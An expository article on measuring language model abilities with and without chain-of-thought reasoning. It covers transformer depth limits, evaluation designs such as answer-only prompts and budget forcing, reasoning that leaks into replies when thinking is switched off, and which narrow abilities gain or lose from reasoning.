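# Measuring Language Model Abilities With and Without Reasoning, and Testing Whether Separate Abilities Combine

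## Narrow tests, reasoning steps and broader tasks

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it sets of questions and scoring the answers. A test of a *narrow capability* isolates one ability, such as recalling a fact or doing one calculation, and uses short items whose answers a grader can check. A *broader task* requires the model to use several narrow capabilities together, usually in sequence. Examples include fixing a bug in a large program and solving even a two-line word problem.

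Narrow tests are easy to run and grade, so evaluators would like to use them in place of the broader tasks they care about. Whether they can depends on how reasoning affects narrow scores and whether those scores predict performance on tasks that combine the abilities. A model may score differently on the same items when it writes out intermediate steps than when it answers at once, and the difference may vary by ability. A model may also pass every narrow test and still fail a task that needs all the abilities tested.

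### One sum as four tests

The answer to "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" is 80, because tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon has 6. An evaluator can make four test items from this question: recall tungsten's number, recall carbon's number, add 74 and 6, and answer the whole question. A model can be tested on each item in two conditions. In the *direct-answer condition*, it must give its number without writing any reasoning first. With a *chain of thought*, it writes intermediate steps before the answer, such as "tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, and 74 + 6 = 80".

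Suppose a model gets the three small items right but wrongly answers 79 to the whole question. It knows every part but fails to combine them. Suppose instead that it gives 75 for tungsten. Then its sum will be wrong even if it adds correctly. Both failures get the same score on the whole question, so only the small items can distinguish them. Real models can score low on such questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that, with no written steps, two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, got 21.1% and 27.3% of two-fact additions right. Models of that size can probably add two small numbers, but those percentages alone don't show how much of the failure comes from missing facts.

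There is some evidence that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that required linking two facts without writing out any reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other came from the real world. The shortfall between knowing the separate facts and answering the combined question (the *compositionality gap*, for which several formulas exist) can therefore depend on where the facts came from as well as how many there are. The tungsten sum is easier than a linked question because neither recall depends on the other, and only the addition depends on both.

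### Why a written step can matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of *layers*. Each layer updates each token's list, using what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones. The network then uses the top layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

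Within one such pass, information only travels upwards. If a 60-layer network works out the values 74 and 6 around layer 40, only the 20 layers above can add them. A result that appears near the top cannot return to the lower layers for more work unless the model writes it down. A written "74" enters at the lowest layer on the next pass, and every later position can read it from there with all the layers still available to process it. Once a model has written "tungsten is 74, carbon is 6", the remaining task is close to the narrow item "74 + 6".

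*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of circuits. A longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers only to work out which of 60 orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. Without a chain of thought, a 2-layer network kept track of about 8 rotations, a 4-layer network about 30, and an 8-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved every length tried, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with unrelated text, accuracy fell to one in sixty, the same as guessing.

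*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) computes upper limits on how many operations Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, can perform in sequence in one pass. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one written token and the next. At the maximum text length, the limit is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations in the largest model. Much of this depth comes from summing long lists of numbers inside each layer, so these figures don't amount to thousands of steps of reasoning.

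### What the theory bounds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the standard theoretical result. If a transformer may write $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on an input of length $n$, which problems it can solve depends heavily on how fast $t(n)$ grows.

| Intermediate tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, problems for circuits of constant depth. This excludes simulating every finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates a stored state. |
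| About $\log n$ | At most the class $\mathsf{L}$, problems solvable with very little memory. Deciding whether a directed path links two points in a network stays out of reach. |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some problems beyond that. |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the class $\mathsf{P}$, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. |

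The proof for finite-state machines shows what the written tokens do. A machine in state $q_{i-1}$ reads symbol $\sigma_i$ and moves to state $q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i)$. The transformer writes $q_{i-1}$ as a token. On the next pass it reads that token, looks up $\sigma_i$ in the input, and writes $q_i$. One pass does one step, and the text serves as the memory between steps. Merrill and Sabharwal extend the same idea to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer, and get

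$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left side means that a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that it can do no more than a machine with memory of about size $t(n)$, since such a machine can store the written tokens and recompute everything else. A later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), adds that with no limit on the chain, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

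These results concern what the architecture can compute. The separations rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept, and the positive results assume a somewhat idealised transformer. A more important caveat for testing, which Merrill and Sabharwal make themselves, is that a positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The limits do apply to trained models of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal analyse, but they concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't rule out a model answering the tungsten question in a single pass.

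A second experiment by He and colleagues shows how far a trained model can fall below what its architecture allows. They gave Alibaba's open Qwen3 models the rotation task in words, which made it harder because the model had to look up each rotation in a table in the prompt. With its chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model named the right orientation after four rotations 62% of the time. Without it, no Qwen3 model got above 3%. He and colleagues present this as the predicted return to guessing, but depth can hardly be the cause, since a 4-layer network managed about 30 rotations. The Qwen3 models also did equally badly on two easier versions of the task that, in theory, need only one pass. They probably never learned to do this kind of lookup without writing out the steps. A low score without a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a task *requires* written steps.

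### From prompting to native reasoning

Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples with step-by-step solutions before each question, and the model imitated them. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It did not help small models, and it lowered the scores of most models under 10 billion parameters.

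A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

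Since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, developers have trained models to write a long chain of thought in a separate phase before the answer, which is called *native reasoning*. Some models let users turn it on or off, which makes its effect easier to measure because the weights, and so any facts they store, stay the same in both conditions. Many current models write out steps unless the evaluator stops them, whereas in 2022 evaluators had to prompt models to do so.

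### Three explanations of a gain

Reasoning may raise a score because the steps divide the problem, because the extra tokens add computation, or because the text helps with recall and formatting. These explanations lead to different expectations about the four tungsten items.

If the steps help by dividing the problem, scores should improve on the whole sum and stay the same on the three small items. The gains should grow with the number of steps that depend on each other, and disappear when the steps are replaced with meaningless text. Much of the 2022 evidence fits these predictions. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, scores rose by 61 points on MultiArith but changed by +3.4 and −2.6 points on two sets of easier problems that need no multi-step calculation. Wei and colleagues also found small or negative changes on one-step problems, although their largest model already scored 90% or more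 on those and had little room to improve.

If the gain comes from extra computation, a row of dots should help about as much as sentences do, because every added token gives the network another position to compute in, and the answer can draw on all of them. But dots should help only with work that can be done in parallel, such as recalling two atomic numbers at once. As He and colleagues point out, the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result back to the network's first layer. Wei and colleagues found that models scored about the same with dots as when answering directly, but *Reading Between the Dots* reports gains from filler in newer models.

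If reasoning text helps a model recall facts, it should improve answers even to questions that can't be split into steps, such as the atomic number of tungsten. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found gains of this sort in *Thinking to Recall*. They switched native reasoning on and off in three models and asked factual questions, most of which need a single fact. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts. Questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than the others, though there were few of them and the uncertainty is wide. The researchers then took the related facts from one model's chain of thought, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and found that giving the model this list with reasoning off recovered most of the gain.

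The control that Wei and colleagues used in 2022 to argue against a recall effect does not test whether a model's own notes help recall. They placed the chain of thought after the answer and found no benefit, but text that comes after an answer cannot influence it. The control shows only that seeing worked examples in the prompt does not by itself help recall.

Answer formatting sometimes accounts for the entire apparent gain from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues measured 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. Guessing would give about half, so 12.7% suggests that the grader could not parse most of the answers. When they ended both prompts with the words "The answer is", the scores became 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, which eliminated the 42-point gain. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers,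 Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that reported gains may come from the prompt or the structure of a benchmark instead of from better reasoning.

The explanations can also be hard to tell apart. A model that writes "hafnium 72, tantalum 73, tungsten 74" may be helping itself recall a stored fact, or it may be counting along the periodic table to a number it could not have produced directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these two cases because derivation, unlike easier recall, can reach facts that the model has not stored. It adds another possibility, that reasoning only makes repeated answers more varied, so that one of many attempts is more likely to be right.

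The effect of reasoning on recall is the one that complicates testing whether separate abilities combine. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy on the tungsten item from 80% to 95%. Accuracy on the whole sum will probably rise too, because the tungsten item is one of its inputs. If we compared direct-answer scores on the parts with a reasoning score on the whole, we would wrongly attribute that improvement to better combination.

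## How to set up the same test with and without reasoning

An evaluator who compares a model's scores with and without reasoning may want to know how much reasoning changes what one set of weights can do, what the model's best possible score is in each condition, or how it will score under the settings of a real product. Each question needs its own test design, and data that answer one well can be misleading about another.

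Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with native reasoning on and off, under the same cap on output tokens. With a cap of 512, the model scored 93.1% with reasoning off and 56.9% with it on. Anyone who must return answers within 512 tokens should therefore turn reasoning off. But most of the runs with reasoning on hit the cap before they finished, so the 36-point gap says little about whether reasoning helps. Nie and colleagues split the score at cap $b$ into two parts:

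$$\mathrm{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

Here $F(b)$ is the share of runs that finish within the cap, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those runs, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of the runs that the cap cuts short. At 512 tokens this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The runs that finish early are probably on easy problems, so the 99.0% likely overstates what the model would score with unlimited tokens. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the two conditions scored about the same.

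### A design for each question

To measure the effect of reasoning within the same weights, the evaluator turns reasoning on or off and keeps the items, worked examples, sampling temperature, answer format and grader the same. The evaluator sets the reasoning cap high enough for nearly every run to finish, gives the answer a separate token allowance, and compares the two conditions item by item. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, compared thinking on and off within each of four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. It left out OLMo 3.1 because its Think and Instruct versions have separate weights. A difference between two such versions combines the effect of reasoning with the effects of any other differences in their training.

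Measuring *the best score in each condition* requires choosing the prompt, examples and sampling settings separately for each, using items outside the test and putting similar effort into both. The comparison can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model with and without its thinking phase on seven sets of mathematics, coding and proof problems. Without thinking, the model did worse on most sets when it had one attempt per problem, but it caught up on all seven when it had many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The difference between the two best scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the prompts may differ as well, but it is the right comparison for finding out what a model *can* do without reasoning.

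To measure *the score under deployment settings*, the evaluator copies the product's system prompt, effort setting, token cap, tools and number of attempts. An unfinished run counts as a failure if the user would get no answer. The grader should not recover answers that the product would not give the user. When a run hit the cap, Nie and colleagues searched the cut-off text for a usable number, which favoured the reasoning condition. A product without that step would probably have scored below 56.9%.

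### One sum in every condition

The item "What is 47 × 6 − 38?" has one intermediate result, 282, and the answer 244. In every condition below, the model must end its response with "Answer:" and a number, and the grader scores only that number. Using the same answer format in every condition keeps differences in parsing from being mistaken for differences in ability.

The *answer-only* prompt is "What is 47 × 6 − 38? Reply with 'Answer:' and the number. Do not write any working." The evaluator turns native reasoning off and, if the interface allows it, starts the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the number naturally comes next. A run is valid only if no working comes before the number. This condition comes closest to testing what the network can compute before it writes anything, so it is the right baseline for testing whether a task needs written steps.

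With multiple-choice items, the evaluator can measure the probability that the model gives to each answer letter instead of having it write a reply. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) did this by adding up the probabilities of every one-token spelling of each letter. After completed chains of thought, the letter with the highest total matched the model's written answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. This supports using the method after reasoning, but doesn't show that the match is as good before any reasoning.

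An *empty thinking block* is a way to skip native reasoning in models that write it between two markers. When a user turns thinking off, Qwen3's software inserts the opening and closing markers with nothing between them, and the model continues from there. Ma and colleagues used a similar method on a model that normally always thinks, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They put the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." between the markers. *AdaptThink* (2025) just forces the closing marker as the first token.

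For the sum, the prompt is "What is 47 × 6 − 38? End with 'Answer:' and the number", followed by the empty block. The weights and the user's prompt are the same as with native reasoning, so this is a good control for the effect of the thinking phase. The model may still write "47 × 6 = 282, and 282 − 38 = 244", so this is not a direct-answer condition. Ma and colleagues' model skipped only the long search and still wrote a stepwise solution. To get a direct answer, the evaluator has to combine the empty block with the answer-only prompt.

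A *prompt for steps* also leaves native reasoning off, but reads "Work through the calculation step by step, then end with 'Answer:' and the number." The grader checks the final answer, 244. The evaluator can separately record whether the intermediate product, 282, appeared, which shows whether an error came from the multiplication or the subtraction. This prompt works on almost any model and keeps all the reasoning visible. The gain over answer-only measures the effect of writing steps, and the further gain from native reasoning measures what the trained thinking phase adds.

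A *structured prompt* also fixes the form of the steps. A plan-first version reads "List the operations in the order you will do them. Then carry them out." A sub-question version reads "Split this into simpler questions, answer them one at a time, and use the answers to solve the original." These prompts should help most when the hard part is choosing the steps. The order of operations in 47 × 6 − 38 is obvious, so a large gain on this item would suggest that formatting or extra text caused the improvement, rather than better planning.

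If the evaluator splits a problem into sub-questions, such as "What is 47 × 6?" and then "What is that minus 38?", the test no longer measures whether the model can break the problem down itself. It also matters whether the model answers everything in one reply or in separate calls, because with separate calls, software can carry 282 from one question to the next, which removes part of the task. These variations should count as different conditions. Fixing the number of steps also doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote a similar total number of tokens under different step limits, because it wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them.

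For *native reasoning at each effort level*, the evaluator keeps the prompt used with the empty block, lets the model think, and changes only the effort setting. The grader scores the final answer, 244, and ignores the thinking text, which many providers hide. People use reasoning models this way. But "low" and "high" are labels for a trained behaviour, not amounts of text, and low effort is not the same as no reasoning, so a report should give the number of reasoning tokens used at each level.

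Comparing reasoning effort levels at equal length can favor lower effort because those runs finish sooner. Carlon and colleagues tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and cut each high-effort run at the point where the low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished. The completed lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of the advantage at short lengths came from lower effort finishing sooner. When both runs were still unfinished, the differences were smaller and neither level was consistently more accurate. So the result doesn't mean that low-effort reasoning is better token for token, and high effort could still reach higher accuracy if allowed to finish. An evaluator should let every run finish when measuring final accuracy, and count late answers as failures when measuring accuracy under a deadline.

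### Forcing the model to stop or continue

*Budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, controls how much native reasoning a model does. To end the reasoning, software inserts the closing marker at a chosen token count, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To extend it, the software replaces the model's closing marker with "Wait". On the sum, an evaluator could end the reasoning after 20 tokens and score the model's answer. If the model is about to finish with 282 − 38 = 254, adding "Wait" gives it another chance to notice the mistake, and the grader scores the answer it gives after the extra reasoning.

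Stating a token limit in the prompt is much less reliable than budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model stayed within a stated limit in two of five evaluation runs, but budget forcing kept it within the limit in all five. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B stated limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, its median reasoning length rose only from about 3,740 tokens under the tightest limit to 3,925 under the loosest. Asking for brevity can also change what the model writes. When Carlon and colleagues told the model to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early, accuracy at a 512-token stop on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of that gain remained even when they compared only runs that were still unfinished at the stop. A brevity prompt should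 therefore be tested as a separate condition from forced stopping.

A forced stop shows what answer the reasoning supports at that point, although the reasoning was not written to end there. The answer should have a separate token allowance so that the stop cuts off only the reasoning. The evaluator should also score every item at every stopping point, using the existing answers for runs that have already finished. Only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's GPQA runs were still going at 8,192 tokens, and scoring those alone would mix up the effect of more reasoning with the difficulty of the questions that need it. As a control, Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's partial reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question. Accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the answers depended on the reasoning about that question.

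The evidence for forced continuation is weaker. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it raised their model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers out of 30. The added word also matters. Blocking the closing marker twice without adding any text lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 93.0% to 90.2%, while adding "Wait" left it at 93.0%. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports cases where "Wait" brought no improvement.

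Adding "Wait" gets more tokens from the model, but it also hints that something may be wrong, so the evaluator should count the answers that turn from right to wrong as well as those that improve. One design in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) adds "Wait" repeatedly until the thinking reaches an exact token count, which fixes the length but can repeat the hint many times. All these methods require control over the model's output, so Ma and colleagues, who used the stopping half of the method, could not apply it to closed models.

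Filler tokens can also take the place of written steps, as a test of whether extra positions help on their own.

### When reasoning leaks into the answer

A model in the direct-answer condition can score too high by reasoning in its visible answer, and switching thinking off often fails to prevent this. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured output length for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

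| Average output tokens | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a GPQA answer is one of four choices, so almost all of this text is working or explanation. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to judge the thinking-off outputs from three sizes of Qwen3, and it labeled 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning. Their published example prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so some of the text was requested. Even so, the thinking-off score of 24% on AIME does not measure performance without reasoning.

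Wang and colleagues also trained versions of one base model on 80,000 examples. One version was trained only on answers without thinking, and another on a mixture of answers with and without it. With thinking off, the mixed version wrote 2,971 tokens per MATH-500 problem and scored 77.4%, while the other wrote 430 and scored 53.1%. On AIME 2024 the difference in length was much smaller, 854 tokens against 583. Training on both kinds of answer can make a model reason even with thinking off, but the extent varies with the test.

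Even on easy items, a model can still write out its working with thinking off. In Nie and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B with thinking off wrote about 150 tokens per GSM8K problem, so their comparison was between long native reasoning and short visible working. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports on a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to have both modes. With thinking off, it averaged 189 tokens per answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where one letter is enough, but only 0.16 reflective words, such as "wait". Token count is therefore a better check than searching for reflective words, which will miss most ordinary working.

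A label such as "Instruct" doesn't guarantee that a model answers without reasoning either. *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) describes a later model, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, that scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 with thinking off. The later model writes thousands of tokens on AIME-style prompts, including doubts and partial attempts. Without token counts, readers could mistake the improvement for a better ability to answer directly.

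Further training can also make the same model leak more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with thinking off, rewarding correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such gains depends on a shift towards the thinking mode. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity with thinking on and off, measured how far training had moved the off mode in that direction, and reversed that shift while the model wrote. This removed 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine trained models that had improved and moved towards thinking.

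Interfering with a network's activity can lower accuracy just by damaging the network, and Liu and Honavar did see more repetitive text. But two of their controls suggest that damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Changes in a random direction had almost no effect on accuracy, and two models that had moved away from thinking during training improved when the researchers reversed the shift. Thinking-off scores from before and after training may therefore come from very different amounts of written reasoning.

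The main check is to count every output token, including hidden ones, and compare the count with the length of a bare answer. "Answer: 244" takes only a few tokens, so an average of 40 means the model is writing something else. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes how to check a closed model. The author looked at the reported number of reasoning tokens, checked that the prompt and the visible reply accounted for the full amount billed, and searched the replies for written reasoning. The author also warns that the research relied heavily on language models and that the exact results depend on choices in the analysis.

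Someone should read a sample of replies, especially the longest ones, because token counts don't show what the text contains. Searching for thinking markers is not enough. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that restart their reasoning after an empty block without writing a new marker. Zhu and colleagues' original 8-billion-parameter model never wrote a closing marker in 1,260 thinking-off replies, even though the replies were long.

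Dropping the runs that leak could bias the score, because models may leak more on hard items. It is better to report the share of leaking runs and give two scores, one that counts them all as wrong and one that counts them all as right. If the two scores are far apart, the prompt needs more work.

### When the format hides an ability

The opposite failure makes a model look less able than it is. A model trained to explain its solutions may have had little training in giving a bare number. Its most likely first words may be "To find the", even when "244" would have been its best guess. A five-token cap then keeps reasoning out of the reply, but the truncated reply is marked wrong. Formatting effects can be large. On StrategyQA, Kojima and colleagues found that replacing the cue "The answer (Yes or No) is" with "The answer is" raised the direct score by more than 40 points.

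A high share of replies without a readable answer is the quickest warning sign. On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance is another. Carlon and colleagues' method is more sensitive because it records the total probability the model gives to all the valid answer letters. If that total is small, the model was likely to write something other than a letter, and its preference among the letters may mean little.

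Testing several answer formats helps to show whether the model lacks an ability or is just unfamiliar with the way the answer is requested. The evaluator might try a bare number, "Answer:" plus a number, and a short sentence with a blank at the end. If accuracy differs a lot between formats, at least one of them is lowering the score. The evaluator should choose the format using items that aren't in the test, because choosing the one that scores best on the test itself inflates the result.

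Examples with answers are a stronger remedy. For the sum, they could show "What is 31 × 4 − 15?" followed by "Answer: 109", and "What is 52 × 3 − 70?" followed by "Answer: 86". The Astra post placed such examples in the conversation as earlier questions and answers. Together with low effort and a clear request, they were enough to get direct answers from Astra, even though low effort normally allows some reasoning. To measure the effect of reasoning, the evaluator needs to use the same examples in the condition with reasoning, adding working only if it is part of what they want to test.

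Easy items with the same kind of answer provide another control. "What is 240 + 4?" also has the answer 244 but needs almost no calculation. A model that gets nearly all such items right with steps should also do so when it answers directly. If its score drops to 80%, the direct-answer format is probably causing errors, and the score on the harder sums is too low as well. Passing this check doesn't prove that the format is harmless, because a prompt might interfere only when the model is less certain of the answer.

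The same checks could help explain why Qwen3 models did so badly without a chain of thought on the rotation task from He and colleagues. If direct-answer examples raised their scores substantially, the models had an ability that the original format didn't bring out. If several formats and good examples made no difference, it would be more likely that the models lack the ability, though an untried prompt could still raise their scores.

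### Conditions, controls and checks

| Condition | What to control | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Native reasoning off; same answer line and examples as the comparison condition | Only a few output tokens; no hidden reasoning; similar scores across formats; easy items near ceiling |
| Empty thinking block | Same weights and user prompt as native reasoning | Length of the visible reply; working in a sample of replies |
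| Prompt for steps | Native reasoning off; same answer line | Steps come before the answer; replies finish |
| Structured prompt | Who writes the plan or sub-questions; one reply or several calls | Model follows the structure; total tokens compared with a plain prompt for steps |
| Native reasoning at each effort level | Same model version and prompt; separate allowance for the answer | Reasoning tokens at each level; share of unfinished runs |
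| Forced stopping | Stopping point; text inserted at the stop; whether the prompt mentions a limit | All items included; lower accuracy with reasoning from another question |
| Forced continuing | Word added; number of times | Answers that change from right to wrong; repetitive text |

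## Which narrow abilities change when the model reasons first

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) published the broadest study of this question before native reasoning became common, *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning helped a lot with mathematics, logic and other tasks that follow exact rules, and very little with anything else.

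Those tests used prompts to make the models write out steps. Studies from 2025 and 2026, some of which switch native reasoning on and off, support the conclusion about mathematics. They also suggest that the small average changes elsewhere can result from gains on some abilities offsetting losses on others.

### Calculation and logic

In the published comparisons, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across these three categories, models averaged 45.5% without reasoning and 56.9% with it. On all other tasks, they averaged 56.1% without and 56.8% with. Scores near 56% leave plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling can't explain the small gain. In Sprague and colleagues' own tests, gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, the larger set of competition problems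 that MATH-500 comes from.

Answer format probably explains little of this. Sprague and colleagues tailored the answer parser to each model and dataset, and checked that models in the direct condition answered early in the reply.

Even on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, writing out reasoning seems to have helped little unless it included some calculation. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply, and those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. The split is slightly circular, since a model writes an equals sign when it calculates. Evaluators also can't sort questions this way before running the test.

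To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated choosing a plan from carrying it out. For example, if a report of 48 people at an event overstates the true number by 20%, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The model first wrote its plan as a short program, or as formal statements for logic problems. It then gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or left software to run the plan. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came only when the model also wrote out the working, and in most settings results were better still when software ran the plan. An evaluator should therefore expect large gains on items with intermediate results to keep track of, and smaller gains where the only difficulty is picking the right operation.

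Newer models fit this pattern. The Qwen3 models did far worse on He and colleagues' rotation task without a chain of thought. But switching thinking on or off can seem to have no effect on easy mathematics if the model writes its working in the visible answer anyway, as Qwen3-8B did on GSM8K. For the same reason, prompting a model for steps should help less if it writes them unasked, so a small gain from such a prompt is not evidence that the model could do without the steps.

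### Commonsense and reading

On multiple-choice tests of commonsense and language understanding, Sprague and colleagues found almost no difference between answering with and without reasoning first. In one of their examples, the model must say where on a river a person could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, but no agreed set of rules leads to it, so the model has little to work through.

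In tests of 14 models on 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, only 59 of 182 comparisons showed a significant gain from reasoning first, under a strict threshold. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where the gains came mainly from mathematics questions. Another ten were on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, a set of long puzzles that includes murder mysteries. StrategyQA and MuSR questions are designed to need several steps.

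However, the number of steps in a question is a poor guide to how much reasoning will help. MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, showed no overall improvement with reasoning. Sprague and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps little when each step is easy, even if there are several.

An average change near zero can also come from gains and losses that cancel out. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, reports that extended thinking helped on questions where a literal reading misses what the speaker wants, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some that depend on how much of a sentence a word applies to. The suggested explanation is that the model's first answer was sometimes right and the extra thinking led it to switch to a wrong one. An evaluator could check this by stopping the model's reasoning at several points, making it answer each time, and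 counting how often a right answer turns wrong.

### Letters and strings

Spelling questions are hard for language models because a token usually covers several letters. To count the letters in a word, a model must have learned how each token is spelled. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on spelling tasks such as counting letters and recognising palindromes. Two of the models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, ran with thinking on and off, with the same weights in both modes.

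The clearest loss was on palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings, half of them palindromes, after seeing zero, one or four examples with answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The statistics that Larni and colleagues report for the four-example test imply that thinking turned 55 right answers wrong and only 2 wrong answers right. A ceiling effect can't explain this loss, because a high score with thinking off limits only how much the model can gain. Unreadable answers can't explain it either, since the grader could parse every reply.

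Nearly all the lost points came from true palindromes. With four examples, the model recognised 90.8% of them with thinking off and 77.3% with it on, and was almost perfect on the other strings in both conditions. Copying mistakes could produce this imbalance. If the model gets one letter wrong when writing a palindrome backwards, the string no longer looks like a palindrome, whereas the same kind of mistake will hardly ever make an ordinary string look like one.

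With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised the model's score by 3.6 points. Thinking lowered the score only when the prompt contained examples, which go straight from the string to the answer and may lead the model to think less carefully. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, also did worse with examples, falling from 95.0% with none to 85.0% with four. But GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model, rose slightly from 98.8% to 99.4%, so examples don't harm every model that thinks.

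Other results in *SyntaxBench* raise doubts about how much the models were thinking. One task asks for the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. It follows exact rules and has many intermediate results, so Sprague and colleagues' findings suggest that thinking should help a lot. Yet with four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored about 33% with thinking off and 30% with it on. Gemma4-31B scored the same with thinking on and off, to one decimal place, in eight of twelve combinations of task and input type. Larni and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning added nothing useful on the easier tasks. Alternatively, the thinking setting may have barely changed what the model wrote. The number of thinking tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

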